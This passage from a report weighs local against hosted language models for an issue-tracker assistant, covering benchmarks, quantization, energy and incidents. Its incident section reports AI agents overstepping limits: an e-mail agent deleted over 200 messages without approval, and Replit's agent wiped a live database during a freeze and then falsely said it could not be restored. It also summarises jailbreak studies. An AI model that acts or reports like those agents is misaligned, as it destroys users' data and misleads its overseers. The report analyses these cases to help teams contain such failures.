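The survey experiment probably worked better because it had one narrow task and a small model trained for it, whose confidence was a useful guide to whether its answers were right. Confidence is less useful when the model has not learned the categories well. On hate speech, Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev was at least 90% confident about 46% of the texts but right on only 67% of those, so a router that accepted these answers would have been wrong about a third of the time. DeBERTa, which was trained on the task, was that confident about 54%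 of the texts and right on 84% of those.

The router itself can be a small model. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026), a model with three billion parameters sorted requests by type with 79% accuracy, in about one second. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 83% but exceeded the time limit the researchers had set in advance. They did not test whether sorting requests correctly led to better answers.

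### Misuse and repeatability

Small models tend to be easier to misuse. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested 15 families of small models with 12 known methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. For 61% of the models, the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the undisguised harmful requests.

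*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that resistance to harmful requests rises steeply with model size within the Llama and Qwen families, but that size predicts resistance poorly across families. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, resisted better than its size would suggest. Disguising the requests made every model more vulnerable. By the study's estimate, a model that complies with 5% of plain harmful requests would comply with roughly 22% to 49% of disguised ones, so a team that tests only plain requests will greatly underestimate how often its model can be made to comply.

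This matters for the issue-tracker assistant only if the model writes replies. Maintainers who train a small model to draft replies should repeat the misuse test afterwards, because the published results come from the model before that training.

Hosted models can also be inconsistent. Iqbal and colleagues sent the same texts to Jev four times, and it gave the same answer every time for 96.4% to 99.8% of them, depending on the task. In a smaller check, the models on the researchers' own computer gave identical results each time. A few changed labels hardly matter in an issue tracker, but they make it harder to tell whether a new prompt has improved anything.

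### A test for the issue-tracker assistant

The maintainers should decide how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake before they see results that could influence them. In this example, sorting a report by hand carries a penalty of 1, an ordinary wrong label 5, and labelling a security hole as something less urgent 50. The table applies these penalties to 1,000 invented reports, ten of which describe security holes, on the assumption that maintainers make no mistakes.

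| Arrangement | Ordinary wrong labels | Missed security holes | Sorted by hand | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers label everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model A, 90% correct | 94 | 6 | 0 | 770 |
| Model B, 87% correct | 129 | 1 | 0 | 695 |
| Model B, with its 200 least certain reports sorted by hand | 60 | 1 | 200 | 550 |

Model B is less accurate but costs less overall because it misses fewer security holes, provided that a missed hole costs more than 35 units. The maintainers only have to agree on whether the cost is above or below 35, not on the exact figure of 50.

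Next, they should set aside the most recent reports for testing, taking them in the order they arrived to keep the natural mix of labels. They should train only on older reports that aren't near-copies of the test reports. Two maintainers should label each test report without seeing each other's answers or a model's, and a third can settle disagreements. If the first two agree on only 85% of reports, a model that scores 85% may already be about as good as the labels allow.

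The number of test reports depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect:

reports needed ≈ 7.84 × *s* ÷ *d*²

Here *s* is the share of reports that exactly one of the two models labels correctly, and *d* is the difference in accuracy. The formula gives the number of reports needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 20%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 reports, or 13 days' worth at 50 a day. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740. In Kanatov and colleagues' study, *s* was 33% for the trained Llama and CodeBERT models, so a comparison like theirs would need over 1,000 reports to detect a 5-point difference.

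Labelling 630 reports twice, at a minute per label, takes 21 hours. At $60 an hour, this costs $1,260, enough to pay the hosted model's $18 monthly bill for nearly six years. The test makes sense if the maintainers care about wrong labels or privacy, but not if they only want to save money.

Security reports need a separate test, because 630 ordinary reports would include only about six. If a model catches all of *n* security reports, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 5% for 60 reports. If one report in a hundred concerns security, the tracker would take 120 days to receive 60, so the maintainers should collect them from the archive. They should also leave these reports out of training and keep the results separate from the overall accuracy.

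The candidates should include keyword rules, a classical classifier, a small trained model and a large hosted model. For a fair comparison, the large model should be given a written definition of each label and a few examples, and if possible the maintainers should also test a version of it trained on the same old reports. They should adjust prompts and confidence limits on a separate set of older reports, then run each candidate on the test reports without further changes. They should also count errors separately for long reports, reports about new features and reports written to manipulate the model, since a candidate could do well on average but fail on any of these groups.

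If two candidates cost about the same in total and miss equally few security holes, the simpler one is the better choice. Maintainers already receive a random one in 20 reports, which will give about 75 checked labels a month after the switch. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a month of these labels measures accuracy only to within about 8 percentage points, so a small decline would take several months to detect. A new label or a new version of the hosted model requires a new test straight away.

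## Measurements of models run locally

A team can estimate how a local model will do in such a test before running it. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by about four months, and models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed by about six to twelve months in 2025. The same model usually answers more slowly and uses more energy per request on a team's own machine than on a busy shared server. Local setups can still save energy, mostly because they use smaller models.

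### How far local models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the institute took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

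This test for catching up is lenient. Epoch resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older rival if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher estimated score would lengthen the lag to six months. The real lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and companies don't always release their most capable hosted models. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of its later results, puts it at six to seven months for cyber security and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

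Many teams can't run the models behind the four-month figure. Pegatron's four-bit copy of GLM-5.2 is 465 GB, so the weights alone would fill 15 graphics cards with 32 GB each. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) reports running another large open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, but using a copy with only about three bits per weight. A team without such a machine can rent the model from a hosting company instead of running it locally.

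Epoch AI separately estimated how far models that fit on one top consumer graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, trailed the best hosted models. The lag was 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the measure, and was longest on LM Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. The data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use somewhat longer than the benchmarks show.

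Epoch estimates that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of at most about 40 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, if the text stays within about 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, may produce 20,000 tokens. The working memory it needs then grows from about 6.6 to 15 GiB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

A one-year lag hardly matters for labelling bug reports, since a classifier that runs on a laptop may be good enough. It matters much more if the maintainers want a local agent to fix the bugs.

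### Everyday questions on local models

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) asked how many ordinary requests local models can already answer. They collected about half a million real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection, another half a million questions on subjects such as mathematics and physics from NaturalReasoning, and 38,500 multiple-choice questions from two knowledge tests, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA.

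The researchers ran more than 20 local models on hardware ranging from an Apple desktop computer with an M4 Max chip to data-centre processors. A smaller test also included a phone. They counted a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token, even if it has many more in total.

| Model | Queries answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
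| gpt-oss-120B | 71.3% |
| The best of more than 20 models for each query | 88.7% |

The study's summary gives the last figure as the share of queries that local models can answer, but a team would need all the models and a router that always picked one that would answer correctly to achieve it. The 71.3% for a single model is a better guide to what a team would get. The combined figure may also be too high, because the study gives two very different figures, 88.3% and 63.0%, for the share of NaturalReasoning questions that at least one local model answered correctly.

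gpt-oss-120B counts as local only under a broad definition, since it has about 120 billion parameters in total and Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran it on a machine with 128 GB of memory. The Qwen models in the table are closer to what an ordinary office computer can run.

Local models have improved quickly. The best one answered 23.2% of the queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period, and the researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. However, some of the progress comes from using a computer with much more memory, because the researchers paired the 2023 model with a 24 GB graphics card and the 2025 model with the 128 GB machine.

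The study's weakest part is its scoring of replies to chat prompts. These prompts seldom have one right answer, so another model judged the replies, and a reply counted as correct if it was at least as good as the one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. On this measure gpt-oss-120B scored 89.2% and GPT-5 81.9%, although GPT-5 did better on all three sets of questions with known answers. The chat score probably depends a good deal on the judge model's preferences. One appendix identifies the judge as GPT-4o and another as Qwen3-235B. If it was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' replies with its own.

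Local models compare less well on questions with fixed answers. The best local model trailed the best hosted one by 7 percentage points on MMLU Pro and by 16 on SuperGPQA. Some of the supporting analyses seem to use far fewer than a million queries. In one, 134 unsolved questions make up 16.5% of the reasoning set, which implies a total of about 800.

The main test covered only single questions, and the researchers left out very long chat prompts and those in other languages. They later added 245 agent tasks. On 80 tasks in a command-line terminal, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded in 37.5% on the Apple machine and 39.7% on a server with eight H100 processors. The difference in success rates is small enough that it could be due to chance. The Apple machine ran a quantized copy of the model and took about 11 times as long.

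*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* later compared local and hosted models on a specialised job involving diagrams of how the parts of a system affect one another. Kimi K2.5, the best local model listed, passed 76% of the tests, compared with 89% for the hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other local setups passed between 53% and 67%. The local models were all very large and ran on an expensive desktop computer, so a team with an ordinary graphics card can expect a wider gap on this kind of work.

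### What quantization costs

Most people who run a model locally use a quantized copy, so its published scores at 16 bits may be too high for them.

Quantizing a model to eight bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026) tested several eight-bit methods, and the four best mostly kept accuracy within 2.5% of the original model's. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), the typical loss at eight or four bits was 1–4%, but an eight-bit copy of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 did 17% worse at recognising the sentiment of film reviews, and a four-bit copy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model did 14% worse on toxic language. These tasks resemble labelling bug reports, so maintainers can't assume that quantization is harmless for simple tasks.

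At four bits the result depends more on the method, the task and the size of the model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a loss of about 2.5 percentage points at each step, from 16 to 8 bits and from 8 to 4. Energy use at four bits was about a third of the 16-bit level. Qwen3-14B scored 49.0% on SuperGPQA at four bits, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits. The researchers conclude that a larger model at lower precision is usually the better choice, but on these figures the two models are roughly equal, since the half-point difference could be chance and they take up similar amounts of memory, about 7 and 8 GB.

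Multi-step calculation degrades first. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

| Bits per weight | Knowledge questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

At three bits, the model still answers many knowledge questions correctly but gets few calculations right, probably because a small error in one step makes all the later steps wrong. At two bits, it does no better on the knowledge questions than random guessing among four answers.

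A better method can avoid most of the damage at three bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) tested llama.cpp's formats on a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. Its score on the arithmetic problems fell from 77.6% to between 68.3% and 74.1%, depending on the three-bit format. Much of the difference may come from how many weights each format keeps at higher precision. Scores on commonsense questions barely changed. A newer method in *Any-Rate* (2026) kept 95% of the original accuracy at 3.5 bits, averaged over eight benchmarks, but only 69% at two bits.

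*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that four-bit copies of reasoning models usually did about as well as the originals on general benchmarks but lost more on reasoning, mainly on long competition math problems. It also reports that quantized reasoning models write longer answers, which uses up some of the time and energy that quantization saves.

A team has to test the exact file it intends to use. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* compared several five-bit formats that were almost equally good at predicting text but differed markedly on arithmetic and on following instructions.

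### Speed for one user and for many

For a single user, the wait depends heavily on the device. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, a four-bit copy of Qwen3-4B took 2.5 seconds per query on an NVIDIA workstation card, 3.5 seconds on the Apple desktop and 37 seconds on an iPhone 16 Pro. Large models can be slow even on expensive machines. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, the Mac Studio took 150 to 260 seconds per query, while the hosted models took 17 to 51 seconds.

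Running a model on a rented data-centre processor can be slower than using a hosted service. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) compared models from the French company Mistral running on several kinds of NVIDIA data-centre processor with the same models used through free and paid APIs. Both APIs finished the benchmark faster than any of the local setups.

Much of the efficiency of hosted services comes from batching, which means processing many requests at once so that each read of the model's weights serves all of them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA B200, a recent data-centre processor.

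| Requests at once | Power | Energy per request | Implied time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 watts | 6,449 joules | 25 seconds |
| 64 | 883 watts | 548 joules | 40 seconds |

The times follow from the power and energy figures, assuming all 64 requests start and finish together. Each user would wait about 60% longer, but the processor would answer roughly 40 times as many requests in the same time.

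One person at a laptop seldom sends enough requests at once to fill a batch. Many users sharing a company server can fill one, but waits grow long when too many requests arrive, as Patil found at 100 per second. A team that shares a server should measure waiting times at its busiest hour, because a test with one user will make the server look much faster than it is under load.

### Energy per request

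The same measurements can be used to compare one model run in different places. A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, about what a ten-watt lamp uses in six minutes.

| Where Qwen3-8B runs | Energy per request |
|---|---|
| Apple desktop, one request at a time | 4.2 Wh |
| B200, one request at a time | 1.8 Wh |
| B200, 64 requests at a time | 0.15 Wh |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't give the first figure directly, but it follows from their success rate and number of correct answers per joule. The data-centre processor uses less than half as much energy even without batching, and about one twenty-eighth as much with a full batch. These figures cover only the processor. Including cooling and the rest of the computer would probably narrow the gap somewhat but not close it.

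*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* reaches a similar result on weaker evidence. It estimates 1.6 Wh per query for hosted models and 5.9 to 10.3 Wh for the Mac Studio. The researchers calculated the hosted models' energy from an average per token in the literature rather than measuring it, which is why all three hosted models have the same figure. For the Mac, they multiplied the query time by an assumed power of 140 watts.

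*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that published figures for the energy a hosted model uses per query differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because some come from tests that don't resemble a busy service. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which energy use was more closely related to the length of the output than to the features of the input. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) therefore bases its estimates on stated numbers of input and output tokens instead of a "typical" query. An assistant that reads a report and returns one label normally uses much less energy than one that drafts a reply.

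Accuracy per watt, the measure that gave *Intelligence per Watt* its title, can mislead a team that wants to save electricity, because watts measure how fast a machine uses energy and the electricity bill depends on the total used. On the terminal tasks, the Apple machine had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt of the eight-processor server when both ran MiniMax-M2.5, but it used 2.9 times as much energy per task because it drew less power but ran for much longer. Power still matters for heat and for the size of the power supply.

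### Savings from size and savings from location

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen3-32B used about 1.8 times as much energy per request as Qwen3-8B on a B200 handling one request at a time. Qwen3-32B also answered more of the queries correctly (69.5% against 57.5%), so the smaller model is the better choice only for requests it can handle.

The researchers simulated a day with 80.2 million queries to measure how much energy a mixture of models could save. In the baseline, Qwen3-235B answered every query on data-centre processors in batches of 16. In the alternative, four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters ran on Apple machines and answered the queries they could, one at a time, while Qwen3-235B answered the rest. Energy use fell by 80.4% with a perfect router and by 64.3% with a router that was right 80% of the time.

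Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models rather than to the local hardware. Their other measurements suggest that a shared server running the same small models in batches would save even more. If the issue-tracker team wants to use less energy, it should first choose a smaller model and then decide on other grounds, such as privacy, where to run it.

The simulation also understates the harm routing errors can do, because it sends every misrouted query to the large model. These errors waste energy but never produce a worse answer, whereas real routers also leave hard questions with small models.

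The energy a computer uses while idle can exceed the energy saved by running a small model on it. The four-bit Qwen3-4B used about 0.15 Wh per query on the workstation card, roughly a tenth of the 1.6 Wh estimated for a large hosted model. Suppose a team buys a computer just for this model and leaves it on all day, drawing 50 watts when idle. Idling then uses 1,200 Wh a day, which the team has to divide among that day's requests.

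| Requests a day | Small model on its own computer | Large hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 Wh each | 1.6 Wh each |
| 830 | 1.6 Wh each | 1.6 Wh each |
| 5,000 | 0.4 Wh each | 1.6 Wh each |

At the issue tracker's 50 reports a day, the small model would use about 15 times as much energy per report as the large one. The 50 watts is an assumption, and a computer that sleeps between requests would use much less energy. The small model's disadvantage also disappears if it runs on a machine that is on anyway, such as the project's existing server, because then only the extra energy for each request counts. Otherwise, the maintainers could label each day's new reports in one batch.

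### Whether a pinned model repeats its answers

Pinning a local model file prevents silent changes to the model. If the assistant still starts labelling reports differently, the maintainers can look for a change in the reports, the prompt or the program.

The same model file can still produce different outputs from the same input, because language models usually pick each token partly at random from the likely ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled tokens this way, which may be one reason gpt-oss-120B's success rate varied by about 2 percentage points between runs. For labelling, the team can set the model to always pick the most likely token.

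Even then, rounding can change an answer. A processor keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. If it keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server may add numbers in a different order when it has more requests to process at once. If two labels are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. In a long answer, one changed token can alter everything after it.

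There is little evidence on how often this happens in practice. In a small check by Iqbal and colleagues, the local models repeated their answers exactly, but a local server handling many users at once might be less consistent than the researchers' own computer.

The maintainers can measure this variation by running the same 200 old reports through the assistant twice at a busy hour and counting the labels that change. If four labels change between identical runs, a new prompt that changes five has probably had little effect. They also need to pin the inference program and its settings along with the weights, and repeat the check after each security update.

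## Incidents in which stopping failed or a supplier withdrew a model

A pinned local model keeps running until its owner changes it, which is an advantage only if the owner can also stop it. In three well-documented failures between 2012 and 2026, automated software did damage that its operators could not stop in time. Users of hosted models can instead lose a model they still want to use. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its newest model for every customer on the day it received a government order. Projects that had another model available continued with that one.

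### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 involved no language model, but it is unusually well documented because the US stock market regulator, the SEC, investigated it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight wrote new code for the router so that it could join a trading programme starting on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much of each order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would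 keep sending orders even after it had bought or sold the full amount the customer ordered.

In late July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the server without the new code began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

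Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring program showed positions but not the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

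Removing the latest change, usually a sensible response to a bad release, failed here because customers' orders still carried the flag, which had a different meaning in the old code. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for halting it and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC's order does not record which step finally stopped the trades.

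Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

A circuit breaker would have prevented nearly all of this. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to the router. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it could have built one for the router. It also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data in another trading system cost it nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without asking whether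 its other systems needed similar controls.

### An e-mail agent with its off switch in another room

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her Mac mini, to manage her e-mail. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When she connected it to her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages. Unlike Knight's staff, she knew what to switch off, but she couldn't do it from where she was.

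"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post of 23 February that PC Gamer reproduced, and she had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds that she tried repeatedly to stop the agent remotely before intervening at the machine. These accounts all seem to be based on Yue's own posts, so they count as one source. But she saw the events herself and had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

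The instruction to wait and the remote commands to stop, which Yue tried first, both depended on the agent's cooperation. She had to cross her home to stop the agent at the computer, so the time the stop command took to reach the program was probably the largest part of the delay, whereas it was the smallest part in the issue-tracker example.

Anyone who runs an agent on their own machine therefore needs a way to stop it remotely without going through the agent. If Yue's mail service had given OpenClaw a separate key, she could probably have revoked it from her phone. Permission to read messages but not delete them would have been better still, since she had only asked for suggestions. She may have been able to recover some of the deleted messages, because many mail programs keep them in a trash folder for a while.

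Yue gave the agent access to her much more important real inbox because it had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox, but those weeks only showed how it behaved in the test inbox. A cap of five deletions a day on the real inbox would have let her find out how the agent behaved there after losing five messages instead of 200.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs programs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted his whole database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted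 it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems.

By the time Lemkin questioned the agent, it had finished deleting the data, so a kill switch would have come too late. The freeze already in force was a kind of stop, but it failed because the agent could still write to the live database. If the agent's database account had been read-only during the freeze, the database would have rejected the command however the agent interpreted its instructions.

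The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. According to Vanlightly, a software engineer who wrote about the case, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. He still lost time, and probably any good changes he had made since the restored version.

Lemkin would have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent. A team should be just as cautious about a stopped agent's list of unfinished work and check it against a log that the agent can't edit. According to the documentation, Replit's rollback also returned the agent's conversation to an earlier state, so anybody who wants to know what went wrong should copy the conversation before rolling back.

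### Two assistants that companies withdrew

Successful stops seldom make the news. Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York, is an exception because its customers had already complained to reporters. In May 2026 it replaced its touch-tone telephone menu with Burt, an AI voice assistant bought from a company named Synerio. In an article that Valley News (2026) republished, nearly a dozen customers said that Burt mumbled drug names, ordered wrong refills and dosages, and couldn't find longtime customers' accounts. One woman had four bottles of a medicine she takes twice a week.

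Callers had no keypad option. Kinney's terms let customers opt out of the tool, but some didn't know they had agreed to it. One customer began going to the shop in person to avoid Burt, but some people in rural areas couldn't do that. Only the company could turn Burt off for everybody, and it thought Burt was working. One director praised the tool for reducing calls to the pharmacy. But calls also fall when people give up, so the number can improve while the service gets worse. A circuit breaker that counts only failed commands has the same weakness.

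Kinney went back to the touch-tone system for calls in early August, about three months after the launch (VTDigger, 2026). The AI tool still sends texts about refills, but only to patients who ask for them. Kinney's president acknowledged that the company had not got the customer experience right.

Once Kinney decided to stop, it could do so quickly because its fallback was a system that customers already knew and said had worked smoothly. Returning to touch-tone did not bring back people who had moved their prescriptions elsewhere, or retrieve the health data that Synerio had already received. Some of the problems may have had other causes, since the reporters wrote only that the problems coincided with the launch, and Vermont already had a shortage of pharmacists.

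Starbucks withdrew an AI tool for counting stock in May 2026, three months after Reuters reported that it often miscounted or mislabelled items. One shift supervisor told Fortune (2026) that stores had also spent a lot of time rearranging their storage areas for it. Starbucks retired the tool quietly, and the public learned of it from Reuters. Many withdrawals must go unreported, since a maintainer who turns off an assistant after two wrong labels, for example, has no reason to tell anyone. Published cases therefore show how stopping can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

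### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers lost a model they wanted to keep, Claude Fable 5, which the company had released on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

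Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The government was worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and that other public models could produce the same results. Projects that depended on Fable 5 had no say in the decision and got no warning.

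GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, on launch day and suspended it there on 12 June, but Copilot users could still choose Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a post by Cosmic, a platform on which customers run AI agents, claims that Cosmic automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 "with zero downtime". This is a vendor's description of its own product, and "zero downtime" means only that the agents kept running, which is easier to achieve than having them do the work equally well.

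An automatic replacement suits some tasks better than others. If the issue-tracker assistant only labels reports and drafts replies, a second model can take over with little risk. If the assistant can also close reports, the team has to test the second model to learn how often it will close the wrong ones. Until then, the team could let the second model label reports but not close them.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the suspension. It came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. A benchmark group called BridgeMind reported that the restored model's debugging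 score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and it blamed the frequent switches to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those figures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Even a much smaller drop would be a reason to test a model again when it returns. Cosmic gave its customers time to test by leaving their agents on Opus 4.8 until they chose to switch back.

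Switching back could also change what happens to a team's data. When customers use Fable 5, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. GitHub noted that the other Claude models in Copilot had no such requirement.

Fable 5 had problems again on 16 July, when faults at a supplier caused errors in Copilot for about four and a half hours. The failure rate averaged 1.4% of requests and peaked at 30.85%. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) told users they could avoid the problem by choosing another model.

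In June, GitHub's and Cosmic's users fell back on hosted models from the same supplier, not on local ones. This worked because the order named only two models. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or if the company's servers had failed, this fallback would have failed too, but a second supplier or a local model would have helped. A local model that fits on a small team's hardware would be a poor substitute for Fable 5 on a long coding task, but the suspension would not have affected a team using a local classifier to label its bug reports.

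Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few projects can have depended on it. Suddenly losing a model that companies had built into their products over a year would probably do much more harm. Central control let Anthropic cut off its customers, but it also let Anthropic give all of them the new classifier.

### Retirements with a month's notice

Suspensions like this one are rare, but suppliers often retire models. GitHub (2026) announced at least three rounds of model retirements from Copilot between January and July 2026.

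| Model | Announced | Retired | Notice | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 13 January | 17 February | 35 days | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 March | 6 May | 36 days | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 July | 1 September | 32 days | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 July | 1 September | 32 days | Claude Sonnet 5 |

A team that waited until the last day to replace Sonnet 4 and then took GitHub's advice had to change models again less than four months later. GitHub said individual subscribers on annual plans could keep Sonnet 4.6. These dates apply to Copilot, and a model may remain available elsewhere after Copilot drops it.

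A replacement may not be ready when a model is retired. GitHub warned in March that companies' administrators might have to enable the new model, so a team that missed the notice could have found on 6 May that its settings allowed no suitable model. Retirement notices can also be wrong. Two days after the February retirements, GitHub corrected its list of suggested replacements and removed a Google model that it no longer planned to retire. A team that had acted promptly in January might have replaced that model unnecessarily.

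A month is long enough to test a replacement if the team has kept its test set. The issue-tracker maintainers could run their 630 labelled reports through the new model in an afternoon and compare the errors. If they first had to collect and label new reports, that would take about half of the month.

Retirements are a stronger argument for local deployment than suspensions are. A team that runs its own copy of a model can choose when to test a successor. With a hosted model, the supplier sets that schedule, and in 2026 it required a new round of testing every few months. Local deployment saves a modest amount of work for a project with one prompt and a good test set, and more for a project with many prompts to check.

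### Failures that recur

Somebody usually had a warning before the damage became serious. Knight received the first e-mail 89 minutes before the market opened, and Kinney's customers complained soon after the launch. Nobody at either company who received these warnings had the job of stopping the system. A team can write down in advance which signs are a reason to stop and who acts on them. For the issue tracker, the rule might be that the maintainer on duty turns off closures after three users dispute them in a day.

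Shared accounts and broad access made these incidents worse. Knight's staff lost time because one account held trades from several sources. Yue's agent had permission to delete messages, although she wanted only suggestions, and Lemkin's experiment had access to a live database. Giving each agent its own account with few permissions takes a small team perhaps an hour.

The lack of a fallback can also delay the decision to stop. Knight's router sent customers' orders to the market, so disconnecting it would have halted part of the business. This may be one reason the technicians tried to repair it while it ran. Kinney could turn off its telephone assistant and still serve callers.

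The lasting damage depended more on whether people could reverse the software's actions than on how fast they stopped it. Nobody stopped Replit's agent before it deleted the database, but Lemkin got his data back because the service had kept an earlier version. Knight stopped its router within the hour but still lost $460 million because the trades had already gone through. A team with little time for safety work should therefore set up a tested backup and a cap on irreversible actions before it works on a faster kill switch.

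## What scans, product records and surveys show about use

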